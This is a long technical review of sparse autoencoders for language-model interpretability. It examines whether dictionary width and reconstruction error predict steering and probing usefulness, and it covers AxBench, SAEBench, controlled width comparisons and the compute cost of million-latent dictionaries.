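Steering uses a latent to put a concept into the subject model's output, whereas probing uses it to detect the concept. The few published studies that vary dictionary width while holding everything else fixed found no consistent benefit to steering. A wider dictionary does offer more directions to choose from, and its more specific latents might give finer control, but the choice of latent and how well its label matches its effect seem to matter more than width.

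### Two ways to steer with a latent

The simplest method adds the latent's direction to the activation:

x′ = x + α·d

Here d is the latent's decoder column and α is the steering strength. The edit does not use the encoder, so the dictionary serves only as a list of labelled directions.

The other method sets the latent's activation to a chosen value α. If it was z before, the result is

x′ = x + (α − z)·d

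This is the same edit, but its strength varies from token to token. With α = 10, a token where the latent is off gets a push of 10, and a token where the latent is already at 12 gets a push of −2. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds the direction instead, to avoid such reversals. Setting α to zero switches the latent off, which researchers call ablation.

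As before, reconstruction error does no direct harm to either edit, so width can matter only through d and z.

### How researchers score steering

A weak push has no visible effect and a strong one ruins the text, so a useful score must reflect both problems. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that does this. The steered model answers ordinary requests, and a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

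score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from Gemma 2 9B:

| Latent's label | Request | Steered answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then advice to drink responsibly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
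| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spain | An example of a Markdown code block | Code with a comment in Spanish | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows a weakness of the judge, which gave no credit for the Spanish comment. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear bias towards any steering method.

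The benchmark compares SAEs with several rivals. In prompting, a language model writes an instruction that tells the subject model to work the concept into its answers. Fine-tuning changes the subject model's weights, and a cheap version called LoRA trains only small additions to them. Difference-in-means produces a direction to add, as an SAE does, but takes it straight from labelled examples:

d = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

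This takes one subtraction and no dictionary.

### Where SAEs stood in AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, and fine-tuning came second. Difference-in-means averaged 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. A method would average about 0.165 if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

Prompting is a strong baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. The SAEs' loss to difference-in-means was stronger evidence against them, because both methods push activations along a single direction, and the SAE's direction worked less well for its labeled concept.

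The benchmark ranks methods and does not compare widths. It used Gemma Scope dictionaries that already had labels on Neuronpedia, a website of automatically written descriptions of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen repeated the SAE test on Gemma 2 9B with labelled dictionaries of 131,072 latents and got similarly low scores. So a dictionary with more than a hundred thousand latents can still steer badly when the experimenter relies on its labels.

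### Choosing better latents

Automatic labels describe what a latent detects, which may differ from what amplifying it does to the model's output. In a 2025 paper, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right latents. They proposed an "output score" that estimates how well a latent can steer the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen built on this idea but took their labels from people. Their data were posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". The method has four steps:

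1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which a latent activates, and predict the tag if that share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score each pairing of a latent and a tag by its false alarms and misses, adjusted so that common and rare tags are comparable.
3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score.
4. Keep the 50 best pairings for each forum.

The steering experiments used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, with dictionaries of 131,072 latents, of which only about 10 were active per token. For each pairing, the model answered 20 requests at each of 20 steering strengths, and the strength was chosen by cross-validation.

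On several forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark, and far better than SAEs did. The method was not tuned on layer 17, so the improvement does not come only from fitting settings to one layer. Prompting still did better overall, so the paper's claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines holds against difference-in-means but not against prompting, the simplest option for most users.

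Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because the model handles a one-word tag better than a long description. But on the concept rating alone, where latents had trailed prompts badly with the Neuronpedia labels, Jørgensen and Hansen found that the gap mostly closed with the new labels, which easier wording alone would not explain.

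Selection itself accounts for part of the gain. The latents the method picked steered better than random ones, even with their original Neuronpedia labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit of selection came from matching latents to human tags. Dictionaries with more active latents steered about as well as those with fewer. However, the researchers could not steer Llama-3.1 8B well with the open Llama Scope dictionaries.

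The result also shows only that some latents steer well. Across all 11 forums, the method keeps at most 550 pairings per layer, or about 0.4% of the number of latents in the dictionary. A user usually starts with a particular concept and needs to know whether the dictionary has a good latent for it, and extra width would be most likely to help with this. The method excludes tags with fewer than 50 posts, which removed many of the rare topics on which a wide dictionary might have had an advantage.

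### Changing only the width

Duan made one of the few controlled comparisons on a language model, using Llama Scope dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1 8B. The layers, text, number of latents tested and steering strength were the same for both. Duan added each latent's direction at layer 16 and measured two main things, stability and side effects. Stability is how consistently the edit changes the model's next-token scores across contexts. Side effects are the number of latents at layer 20 that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

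Duan tested whether easily computed statistics could predict which latents would steer cleanly. For each width, he measured 300 latents, fitted a model to some of them, and used it to pick 25 others expected to steer cleanly and 25 expected not to. He then tested both groups on new text.

| Width and prediction | Stability (higher is better) | Side effects (lower is better) | Change in next-token scores |
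|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768, clean | 0.220 | 0.209 | 12.8 |
| 32,768, messy | 0.212 | 0.281 | 12.8 |
| 131,072, clean | 0.260 | 0.248 | 13.8 |
| 131,072, messy | 0.222 | 0.293 | 13.0 |

In the narrower dictionary, the latents picked as clean had significantly fewer side effects. In the wider one, both measures favoured the clean group, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.08 for stability and 0.09 for side effects). Another way of picking latents gave a significant difference in stability at the larger width (p = 0.012), but that was the lowest p-value from six tests. Duan concludes that side effects remain predictable in a wider dictionary but that the practical benefit of screening becomes less stable. With only 25 latents per group, the evidence for even that change is weak.

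The table does not show that the wider dictionary steers better or worse. Its latents had slightly higher stability, but the side-effect counts are not comparable across widths because the layer-20 dictionary used to measure them also became four times as wide. Steering at the same strength changed next-token scores by about as much at both widths. This comparison is only rough, since the selection favoured latents with mid-sized predicted effects.

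### Fifteen dictionaries on an astronomy model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, ran a larger sweep on AION-1, which estimates properties of galaxies from images and other survey data. One of its inputs is a map of where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels cut the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79%, even though the image was unchanged. The steering task was to reverse this drop by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. The score is the share of the drop that the vector reverses, so no language model is needed as a judge.

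Kendiukhov trained 15 BatchTopK dictionaries with three widths and three sparsities. For each dictionary, he built a steering vector from the latents that responded most selectively to a correct map, and he scaled all the vectors to the same length. At the steering strength he had chosen in advance, a random vector restored 13.4% of the brightness, difference-in-means restored 64.3%, and directions from principal component analysis restored 68% to 73%. The dictionary vectors restored 26.0% to 74.7%, and only two of the 15 beat difference-in-means.

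Both of those had 32,768 latents, the largest width in the sweep. The full results do not support a general benefit of width:

| Active latents (k) | 2,048 latents | 8,192 latents | 32,768 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one run) | 38.7% | 37.4% | 74.7% |
| 32 (average of three runs) | 57.4% | 30.6% | 58.7% |
| 64 (one run) | 63.0% | 53.5% | 36.4% |

The widest dictionary had the highest recovery at k = 16 but the lowest at k = 64. At k = 32, the middle width did worst. Three dictionaries with 2,048 latents and k = 32 that differed only in random seed restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, a spread of 18.4 percentage points. Training only one dictionary at each width could therefore produce a trend in either direction by chance.

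Nominal width is a poor guide here because many latents are dead. At k = 32, only about 28% of the latents in the widest dictionaries were alive, compared with 90% in the middle ones, leaving roughly 9,200 and 7,300 live latents. Despite these similar counts, one group restored almost twice as much brightness as the other, so something other than the number of live latents must explain most of that difference.

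The sweep covers one layer of one model, and its dictionaries were trained on a dataset of only 576,000 activations, whereas language-model dictionaries are often trained on billions. Kendiukhov also chose latents by how they responded to the map rather than by their causal effects. The work on Gemma suggests that a better selection method might change the ranking.

### Other evidence on width

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) varied width when steering CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The method uses an image's own latents to adjust its representation before classification. With k fixed at 64, accuracy was 64.54%, 64.52% and 64.54% for dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times the length of the activation vector. Width therefore made almost no difference here, but improving a classification is a different task from making a model write about a chosen concept.

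Shrinking a dictionary may improve steering. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-70M, with and without a penalty on large weights. The penalty left only 1,699 latents alive. A language model judged whether steering moved the text towards each latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary dictionary and 13.0% for the penalized one.

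Those rates leave out latents that had no valid description. The ordinary dictionary's sample of 300 had none, while the other dictionary's sample had 115. Counting all the missing tests as failures would lower the second rate from 13.0% to 8.0% and remove most of the advantage. Jedryszek and Crook attribute the gain mainly to the removal of redundant latents, and suspect that an ordinary dictionary with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones. They did not train such a dictionary, so the effect of the penalty can't be separated from the effect of size.

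Sparsity may help keep an edit local. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with an otherwise identical one whose penalty does not produce sparsity. Both could steer towards the target class, but in all three models tested, the sparse one caused less movement relative to other classes. This is consistent with the finding on Gemma that very sparse and less sparse dictionaries steer about equally well, because both kinds are sparse.

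### How far one latent's effect spreads

Gao and colleagues measured precision in GPT-2 small by setting the latents active on a token to zero, one at a time. After each ablation, they recorded the change in the model's score for every possible next token at that position and the next 15. They subtracted the median change at each position because shifting all scores equally doesn't affect the predictions.

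They then calculated an effective number of affected outputs:

(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

This measure equals m when m outputs change equally and the rest stay the same. For example, changes of 3, 0, 0 and 0 give 1, and changes of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4. Dividing the measure by the total number of outputs gives a fraction, and a lower fraction means the effect is concentrated in a smaller share of the outputs.

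The fraction was 10% to 14% for SAE latents and 60% for single entries of the residual stream. A random pattern of changes would give about 64%. Ablating a latent therefore has a much more concentrated effect than ablating a residual stream entry, but the effect is still broad. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 10% to 14% is equivalent to changing the scores of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens at every position.

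Effects generally became more concentrated as the dictionaries widened, and also as k increased, until the trend with k reversed at k = 512, where the latents activate densely. This is the best evidence that width improves precision. However, it comes from one small model and from removing latents where they are naturally active, whereas steering usually adds them where they are inactive.

The measure also does not depend on the size of an effect. Multiplying every change by ten leaves the fraction the same, so a latent with a tiny but concentrated influence scores well, and a better score does not guarantee more control.

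### Finer control or weaker effects?

A specific latent need not have a weak effect, because the experimenter chooses how much of its direction to add. The greater difficulty is that the direction may include unwanted detail. In the earlier example of absorption, a latent for the word "short" has the direction (p + q)/√2, where p represents "starts with S" and q is specific to the word. Adding this direction to promote words that start with S adds an equal amount of q, so the text should drift towards "short" in particular. The same direction suits someone who wants the word "short", because they need both parts.

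When a broad concept has split into several latents, steering with them together can help. Anthropic's widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had eleven latents about San Francisco. Suppose each latent's direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally large specific part, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Averaging the eleven directions would keep the shared part and leave a specific part √11 (about 3.3) times smaller than any single latent's, but the experimenter would have to find all eleven latents first.

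Absorption can weaken suppression without weakening promotion. In the same example, the general "starts with S" latent still has the correct direction p, so adding it works as well as it would without absorption. Switching it off on the word "short" does nothing, because it is already at zero there and the other latent carries the information. Wider ordinary dictionaries tend to have more absorption, so they may be less reliable for removing a broad concept even if they are just as good at adding one.

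Crowding may also make wider dictionaries worse for steering. Adding latents to a space of fixed dimension should bring their directions closer together, and Duan found that in GPT-2 small, latents whose directions had close neighbours tended to disturb more latents later in the network (rank correlation 0.47). In Llama-3.1 8B, though, the best predictor of these disturbances was how strongly a latent's direction acts on the next-token scores, so crowding may matter less in larger models.

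## Does reconstruction error predict usefulness across many dictionaries?

Widening a dictionary without changing anything else lowers its reconstruction error and improves some measures of usefulness, but worsens others. Reconstruction error predicts usefulness even less well when dictionaries also differ in design, sparsity or training, and the dictionary with the lowest error often doesn't have the best latents.

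### The cost of naming the active latents

Gao and colleagues warned that setting the errors of different widths side by side is "not a fair comparison", because a wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck. The difference is easy to calculate. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k active latents from n, so naming the choice takes up to log₂ C(n, k) bits. When n is much larger than k, this is close to

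k·log₂ n − log₂ k!

With 32 active latents, the second term is about 118. This gives the earlier figures of 32 × 17 − 118 = 426 bits for 131,072 (2^17) latents and 32 × 24 − 118 = 650 bits for 16.8 million (2^24). Each doubling of width adds 32 bits, one for each active latent. These figures are upper limits, because some latents activate far more often than others and an efficient code would use fewer bits to identify the frequent ones.

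A fairer comparison holds the error fixed and counts the bits needed to identify which latents are active. Under OpenAI's joint law for GPT-4, a dictionary of 16,384 latents reaches an error of 0.40 with about 224 active latents, which takes about 1,700 bits. A dictionary of 131,072 latents reaches the same error with 42 active latents and about 540 bits. At these widths, the wider dictionary describes activations more compactly, even though each active latent takes more bits to identify.

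The infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent shows that a concise description can still be meaningless. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* finds a similar limit for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. As they widen, the best solution divides the data into finer and finer categories, until each distinct activation direction in the data has its own latent. The analysis assumes at least N(N + 1)/2 latents for N activations, or about half a million for a thousand activations. No real dictionary is nearly that wide relative to its training data, so the result describes a tendency.

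Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing dictionaries by description length instead. They treat an SAE as a code for communicating activations and prefer the explanation that is accurate and short. They also require that a person can understand each latent on its own. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the best dictionary had latents for line segments. It beat dictionaries of whole memorised digits and dictionaries of tiny fragments. Whole digits need few active latents but a very large dictionary, while tiny fragments need a small dictionary but many active latents.

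Description length therefore favours an intermediate width on these images, but we can't infer the best width for language models from this. If the only drawback of a wider dictionary were the extra bits needed to name its latents, the GPT-4 calculation would put the best width well above 16,384. Counting the dictionary as part of the message would favour narrower dictionaries only slightly. At 8 bits per entry, 131,072 directions the length of GPT-2 small's activation vectors take about 0.8 billion bits, which is less than one bit per token over a billion tokens.

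### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries for SAEBench to compare reconstruction with other measures of quality. The seven designs were ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, Gated (which decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly) and P-annealing (which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training). The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with targets of 20 to 640 active latents. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Every dictionary trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

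The suite has eight tests. The last column combines the results for these dictionaries with those for Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents.

| Test | What it measures | As width grows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction | Improves |
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent activates | Improves |
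| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents detect a known concept | Changes little |
| Absorption | How much other latents take over from the main latent for a first letter | Gets worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted clue from a classifier | Gets worse for most designs, generally improves for Matryoshka |
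| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier | Gets worse in Gemma Scope |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others | No trend reported |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but spares other knowledge | Depends mainly on the layer |

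As an example of SCR, suppose a classifier learns to separate professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It learns gender as well as profession. The experimenter deletes the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and tests the classifier on a balanced set. If its accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and a classifier trained directly on profession scores 0.95, the SCR score is (0.74 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60), or 0.4.

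### Changing only the width

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, while absorption and SCR got worse for most. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, since a concept spread over more latents is harder to remove by deleting a fixed number of them. Varying the number deleted from 5 to 500 did not eliminate the decline in SCR. However, ReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

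All widths were trained on 500 million tokens, so the wider dictionaries were further from convergence, which could explain some of the decline. But the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained for much longer, showed the same split between improving and worsening scores as width grew from 16,000 to a million latents. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries were probably undertrained too.

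A larger problem is that SCR and TPP, two of the three worsening scores, are unreliable. Chanin tested them on artificial activations built from known features, using 35 trained dictionaries and one perfect dictionary whose latents matched the true features exactly. With ten latents deleted, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between SCR and feature recovery was 0.65 with ten deletions, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. The correlation for TPP was about zero with ten deletions. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores also fell during training when 500 latents were deleted, which would mean training makes dictionaries worse.

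Absorption is therefore the strongest evidence that increasing width does harm. The absorption metric detects one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality, so Chanin did not audit it.

Sparse probing predicted feature recovery much better in the audit. For concepts the dictionaries could capture, the rank correlation between the two was 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. Sparse probing scores also barely change with width, both in SAEBench and in the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues. But the test can become too easy. When probes could use 16 latents to detect a single feature, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 99%, even though the average match between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing scores could therefore stay flat even as dictionaries improve.

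OpenAI's results on GPT-2 small were more favourable, with probing, explanations and the precision of ablations generally improving as width grew. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Splitting a concept into narrow latents can improve results on OpenAI's tests, because such latents are easy to describe and have concentrated effects. But it worsens results on absorption and SCR, where good results depend on a whole concept staying within a few latents.

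### Changing the design

With fewer than 100 active latents, BatchTopK dictionaries had the best reconstruction by SAEBench's measure, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Although Matryoshka came fifth in reconstruction, it came first on five of the eight tests when 40 to 200 latents were active: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. If SCR and TPP are discounted because of Chanin's audit, Matryoshka still came first on three. With more than 200 active latents, it was often no better than the others, and its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M.

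Which of two dictionary designs reconstructs better is a poor guide to which will do better at a particular task. P-annealing beat Gated on absorption despite lower loss recovered. ReLU dictionaries reconstructed worst and also came last on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, so poor reconstruction isn't an advantage in itself. But the widest ReLU dictionaries, with more than 200 active latents, gave the best single-latent probes of all.

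With artificial data, researchers can check whether the better reconstruction comes from learning the true features. *SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space and arranges many of the features in hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. All the dictionaries have 4,096 latents. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit dictionaries, which pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the features poorly.

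Packing the same features into fewer dimensions made their directions overlap more. Matching Pursuit then explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error. In another experiment, stronger correlations between features increased the variance explained but made latents slightly less accurate at detecting them.

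*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used dictionaries with exactly as many latents as there were features, 3,200, and the correct average of 20 active at a time, so the wrong width or sparsity can't explain the features they missed. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, the three designs mentioned earlier, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. TopK explained about the same share of the variance, 71%, but recovered 43% of the features. Dictionaries with the same width, sparsity and error can therefore differ about fivefold in how many features they recover.

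Matryoshka came first in one of the two benchmarks and did badly in the other. The benchmarks differ in several ways, including the hierarchies in their data and whether the dictionary has as many latents as the data has features. Rankings of designs on artificial data may therefore not carry over to language models. TopK's advantage in *Sanity Checks*, for example, did not hold on Gemma 2 2B.

Comparing very different dictionaries can also exaggerate how well quality metrics agree. Chanin compared four dictionaries that used either BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, with 50 or 100 active latents. Different metrics' rankings of these dictionaries had an average correlation of 0.44. Among four Matryoshka dictionaries that differed only in their number of nested groups, the average was 0.08, and just seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction.

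Noise in the benchmark makes small benefits of width hard to detect. Under OpenAI's scaling law, doubling a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 32 active, lowers the predicted reconstruction error by about 6%. In Chanin's repeated runs on one Gemma Scope dictionary, SAEBench's original single-latent probing score averaged 0.722, and two single runs had to differ by 0.035, or about 5%, for the difference to be reliable. If doubling the width also raised the probing score by 6%, the gain would be only just large enough to detect.

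### Changing the sparsity

A dictionary with too few active latents can reduce its error by mixing features together. Suppose two features, p and q, have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 whenever they occur. Among the tokens that contain either, 40% contain both, 30% only p and 30% only q. The dictionary has two latents, but only one can be active on each token.

| Latents | Error on p or q alone | Error on both | Average squared error |
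|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| (2p + q)/√5 and (p + 2q)/√5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The mixed latents halve the error, and no other pair of mirror-image mixtures has a lower error. Training would therefore favour the mixed latents over the true features. If two latents could be active at once, p and q would reconstruct every token perfectly.

Widening the dictionary also removes the reconstruction error without fixing the problem. A third latent in the direction p + q lets the dictionary reconstruct every token perfectly with one active latent per token, but the latents for p and q then don't activate on tokens that contain both, much as in absorption.

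Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in 2025 that SAEs learn incorrect features when the number of active latents is wrong. Their experiments on *SynthSAEBench* vary this number from 15 to 45, while the data average 34 active features. Allowing more active latents made each latent detect more occurrences of its feature but also produced more false positives. Chanin's audit, which used the same artificial data, found that for most designs overall detection accuracy peaked at a particular sparsity and then declined. Reconstruction error can't locate that peak, because it usually keeps falling as more latents become active.

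The correct number of active latents for a language model is unknown, and the best number differs across SAEBench tests. TPP and RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 active latents, sparse probing and SCR scores were best at moderate numbers, and fewer active latents often helped interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise. Raising k, the number of active latents, to lower reconstruction error can therefore improve one downstream score and damage another, even at the same width.

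### Dictionaries with random parts

Another way to test the link is to make reconstruction worse on purpose. The researchers behind *Sanity Checks* trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but kept some of the weights random. In one version the decoder directions never changed, so only the rest of the dictionary could learn. In a softer version each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random and training adjusted the thresholds and the decoder. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

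| What stayed random | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions, within 37 degrees | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions, completely | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The two versions with random directions show how poorly reconstruction predicts the other scores. The version with completely fixed directions had about twice the reconstruction error of the one whose directions could turn, but it gave better probes. The version whose directions could turn did better on RAVEL. Restricting the directions barely changed the automated interpretability score, which was 0.88 when they could turn and 0.90 with ordinary training.

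*Sanity Checks* reports 30 comparisons between ordinary training and random baselines, across designs, layers and two subject models. Ordinary training explained significantly more variance in all 30, and was significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 and at RAVEL in 20. The paper concludes that the baselines match trained dictionaries, but its statistics support a weaker claim, that ordinary training improves latents by much less than the difference in reconstruction would suggest.

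The softer version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that starts roughly perpendicular to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it ends up with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to that feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent with this much alignment can carry a good deal of information about the feature, which makes its high RAVEL score less surprising.

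SAEBench includes a different baseline, a subject model with random weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of about 16,000 latents on Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights. The dictionaries for the trained model did far better on sparse probing and SCR but only slightly better on automated interpretability. Automated interpretability is also one of the two scores that improve most consistently as dictionaries widen, so part of that improvement may reflect text patterns that even a random model's activations contain.

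### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

A gain in interpretability may not make a dictionary more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 dictionaries, covering five designs, six sparsities and three subject models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated score and usefulness with AxBench's steering score. They steered with 100 latents from each dictionary, using five of ten instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to test it. All the dictionaries had about 16,000 latents, and the study did not relate either score to reconstruction error, so it covers only the link between interpretability and usefulness.

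Wang and colleagues compared all 4,005 pairs of dictionaries and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. Their statistic, Kendall's tau, is 1 if the interpretability and steering rankings always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they always disagree. It was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs, ignoring ties.

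The association varied with sparsity:

| Active latents, approximately | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 dictionaries, and only the first result is statistically significant. The average correlation is 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the overall correlation of 0.30 may therefore exist because sparsity affects both scores. The correlation was also positive within each subject model, from 0.22 on Gemma 2 2B to 0.46 on Qwen, but those comparisons mix designs and sparsities.

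Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40, depending on the model. A dictionary's interpretability did not predict how much it gained from this selection (tau of −0.07). They interpret this as evidence that interpretability and usefulness are even less closely related among the latents that steer best. But they measured the percentage gain, which tends to be larger for dictionaries that started with low scores, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to the final steering score.

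Jørgensen and Hansen present their results on Gemma 2 9B as evidence that people who want to steer need not choose very sparse dictionaries. This is compatible with the pattern across sparsities, because interpretability scores may be a better guide to steering in sparse dictionaries even if less sparse ones contain latents that steer equally well.

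## What does a million-latent dictionary cost?

A dictionary of a million latents for one layer of Gemma 2 9B has nearly as many weights as the model itself, but training it takes only about 1/600 of the compute used to train the model. The resources required become substantial when researchers want dictionaries for every layer, at several sparsities, with a description of every latent. Gemma 2 9B is a good example because Google DeepMind published its dimensions and the training budgets of its dictionaries, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the same information for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

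### One layer of Gemma 2 9B

The model's activation vectors have 3,584 entries. With 1,048,576 latents, the encoder and the decoder each need 3,584 × 1,048,576 weights, or about 3.76 billion, which makes 7.5 billion in total. At 32 bits per weight, the precision Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope, the weights take up 28 gibibytes (GiB, about 30 gigabytes).

Training needs several times more memory, because the processors must also hold a gradient and usually two optimiser running averages for each weight. Together with the weights, these take 112 GiB. The encoder's outputs for one batch of 4,096 tokens, Gemma Scope's batch size, take another 16 GiB.

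For training operations, Mudide and colleagues use the standard estimate of six per weight per token. Gemma Scope's million-latent dictionaries trained on 16 billion tokens, so each took about

6 × 7.5 billion × 16 billion = 7.2 × 10^20 operations

Google trained Gemma 2 9B itself on 8 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about 4.3 × 10^23 operations. In practical terms, Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds to process one batch for a dictionary of 131,072 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At the same efficiency, a dictionary eight times as wide would train for about 16 days on those eight chips. (They used newer chips for most of their widest dictionaries.)

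The subject model also has to produce the activations. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and only the first half of the model has to run to reach layer 20. Processing sixteen billion tokens this way takes about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, a fifth of the number needed to train the dictionary.

Storing those activations at 32 bits takes about 209 tebibytes (TiB, about 230 terabytes). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model again. Storing them suits researchers who retrain dictionaries with different settings. The disks must also be fast, especially for narrow dictionaries. At the speed above, training a dictionary of 131,072 latents requires reading about 1.2 GiB of activations per second. A dictionary with a million latents would require about 0.15 GiB per second,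 because each training step takes longer.

Using a trained dictionary takes less compute than training it, but every token requires that compute again. The last column of this table compares the encoder's operations with those of a full pass through Gemma 2 9B. The decoder adds almost no operations because it uses only the active latents.

| Width | Weights | Size at 32 bits | Added cost of running the model |
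|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.12 billion | 0.4 GiB | 0.7% |
| 131,072 | 0.94 billion | 3.5 GiB | 5% |
| 262,144 | 1.9 billion | 7 GiB | 10% |
| 1,048,576 | 7.5 billion | 28 GiB | 42% |

Monitoring a few known latents takes far less compute with a JumpReLU dictionary than with a TopK one. Checking one JumpReLU latent against its threshold takes 3,584 multiplications, the same as a linear probe, whereas TopK requires running the whole encoder.

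### Labelling a million latents

McDougall and colleagues label latents with the usual automated method but give no price. A rough estimate is 5,000 tokens per latent, or about 5 billion for the whole dictionary, assuming the labelling model reads 20 passages of 100 tokens to write each description and 20 more to test it, plus instructions.

If the labelling model has 70 billion parameters, reading those tokens takes about 7 × 10^20 operations, as many as training the dictionary. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, labelling would cost about $5,000 per layer. Even for a latent that activates only once in 10 million tokens, 400 million tokens of text should supply the 40 passages. Processing that text takes only about 1% as many operations as training the dictionary.

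A stricter test costs much more. The description "the word 'stop'", for example, is too broad for a latent that activates only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". To catch such errors, researchers need the labelling model's predictions on ordinary text to count how often the latent stays off on text that matches its description. Gao and colleagues found this "extremely expensive" with GPT-4, so they used short token patterns instead of written descriptions.

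Users can also leave most latents unlabelled. Templeton and colleagues say that a dictionary is trained once and yields millions of directions, and that finding the relevant ones usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts. A probe needs its own labelled dataset for each concept. A dictionary therefore makes more sense than probes for studying many concepts, but little sense for building a single detector.

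### Every layer

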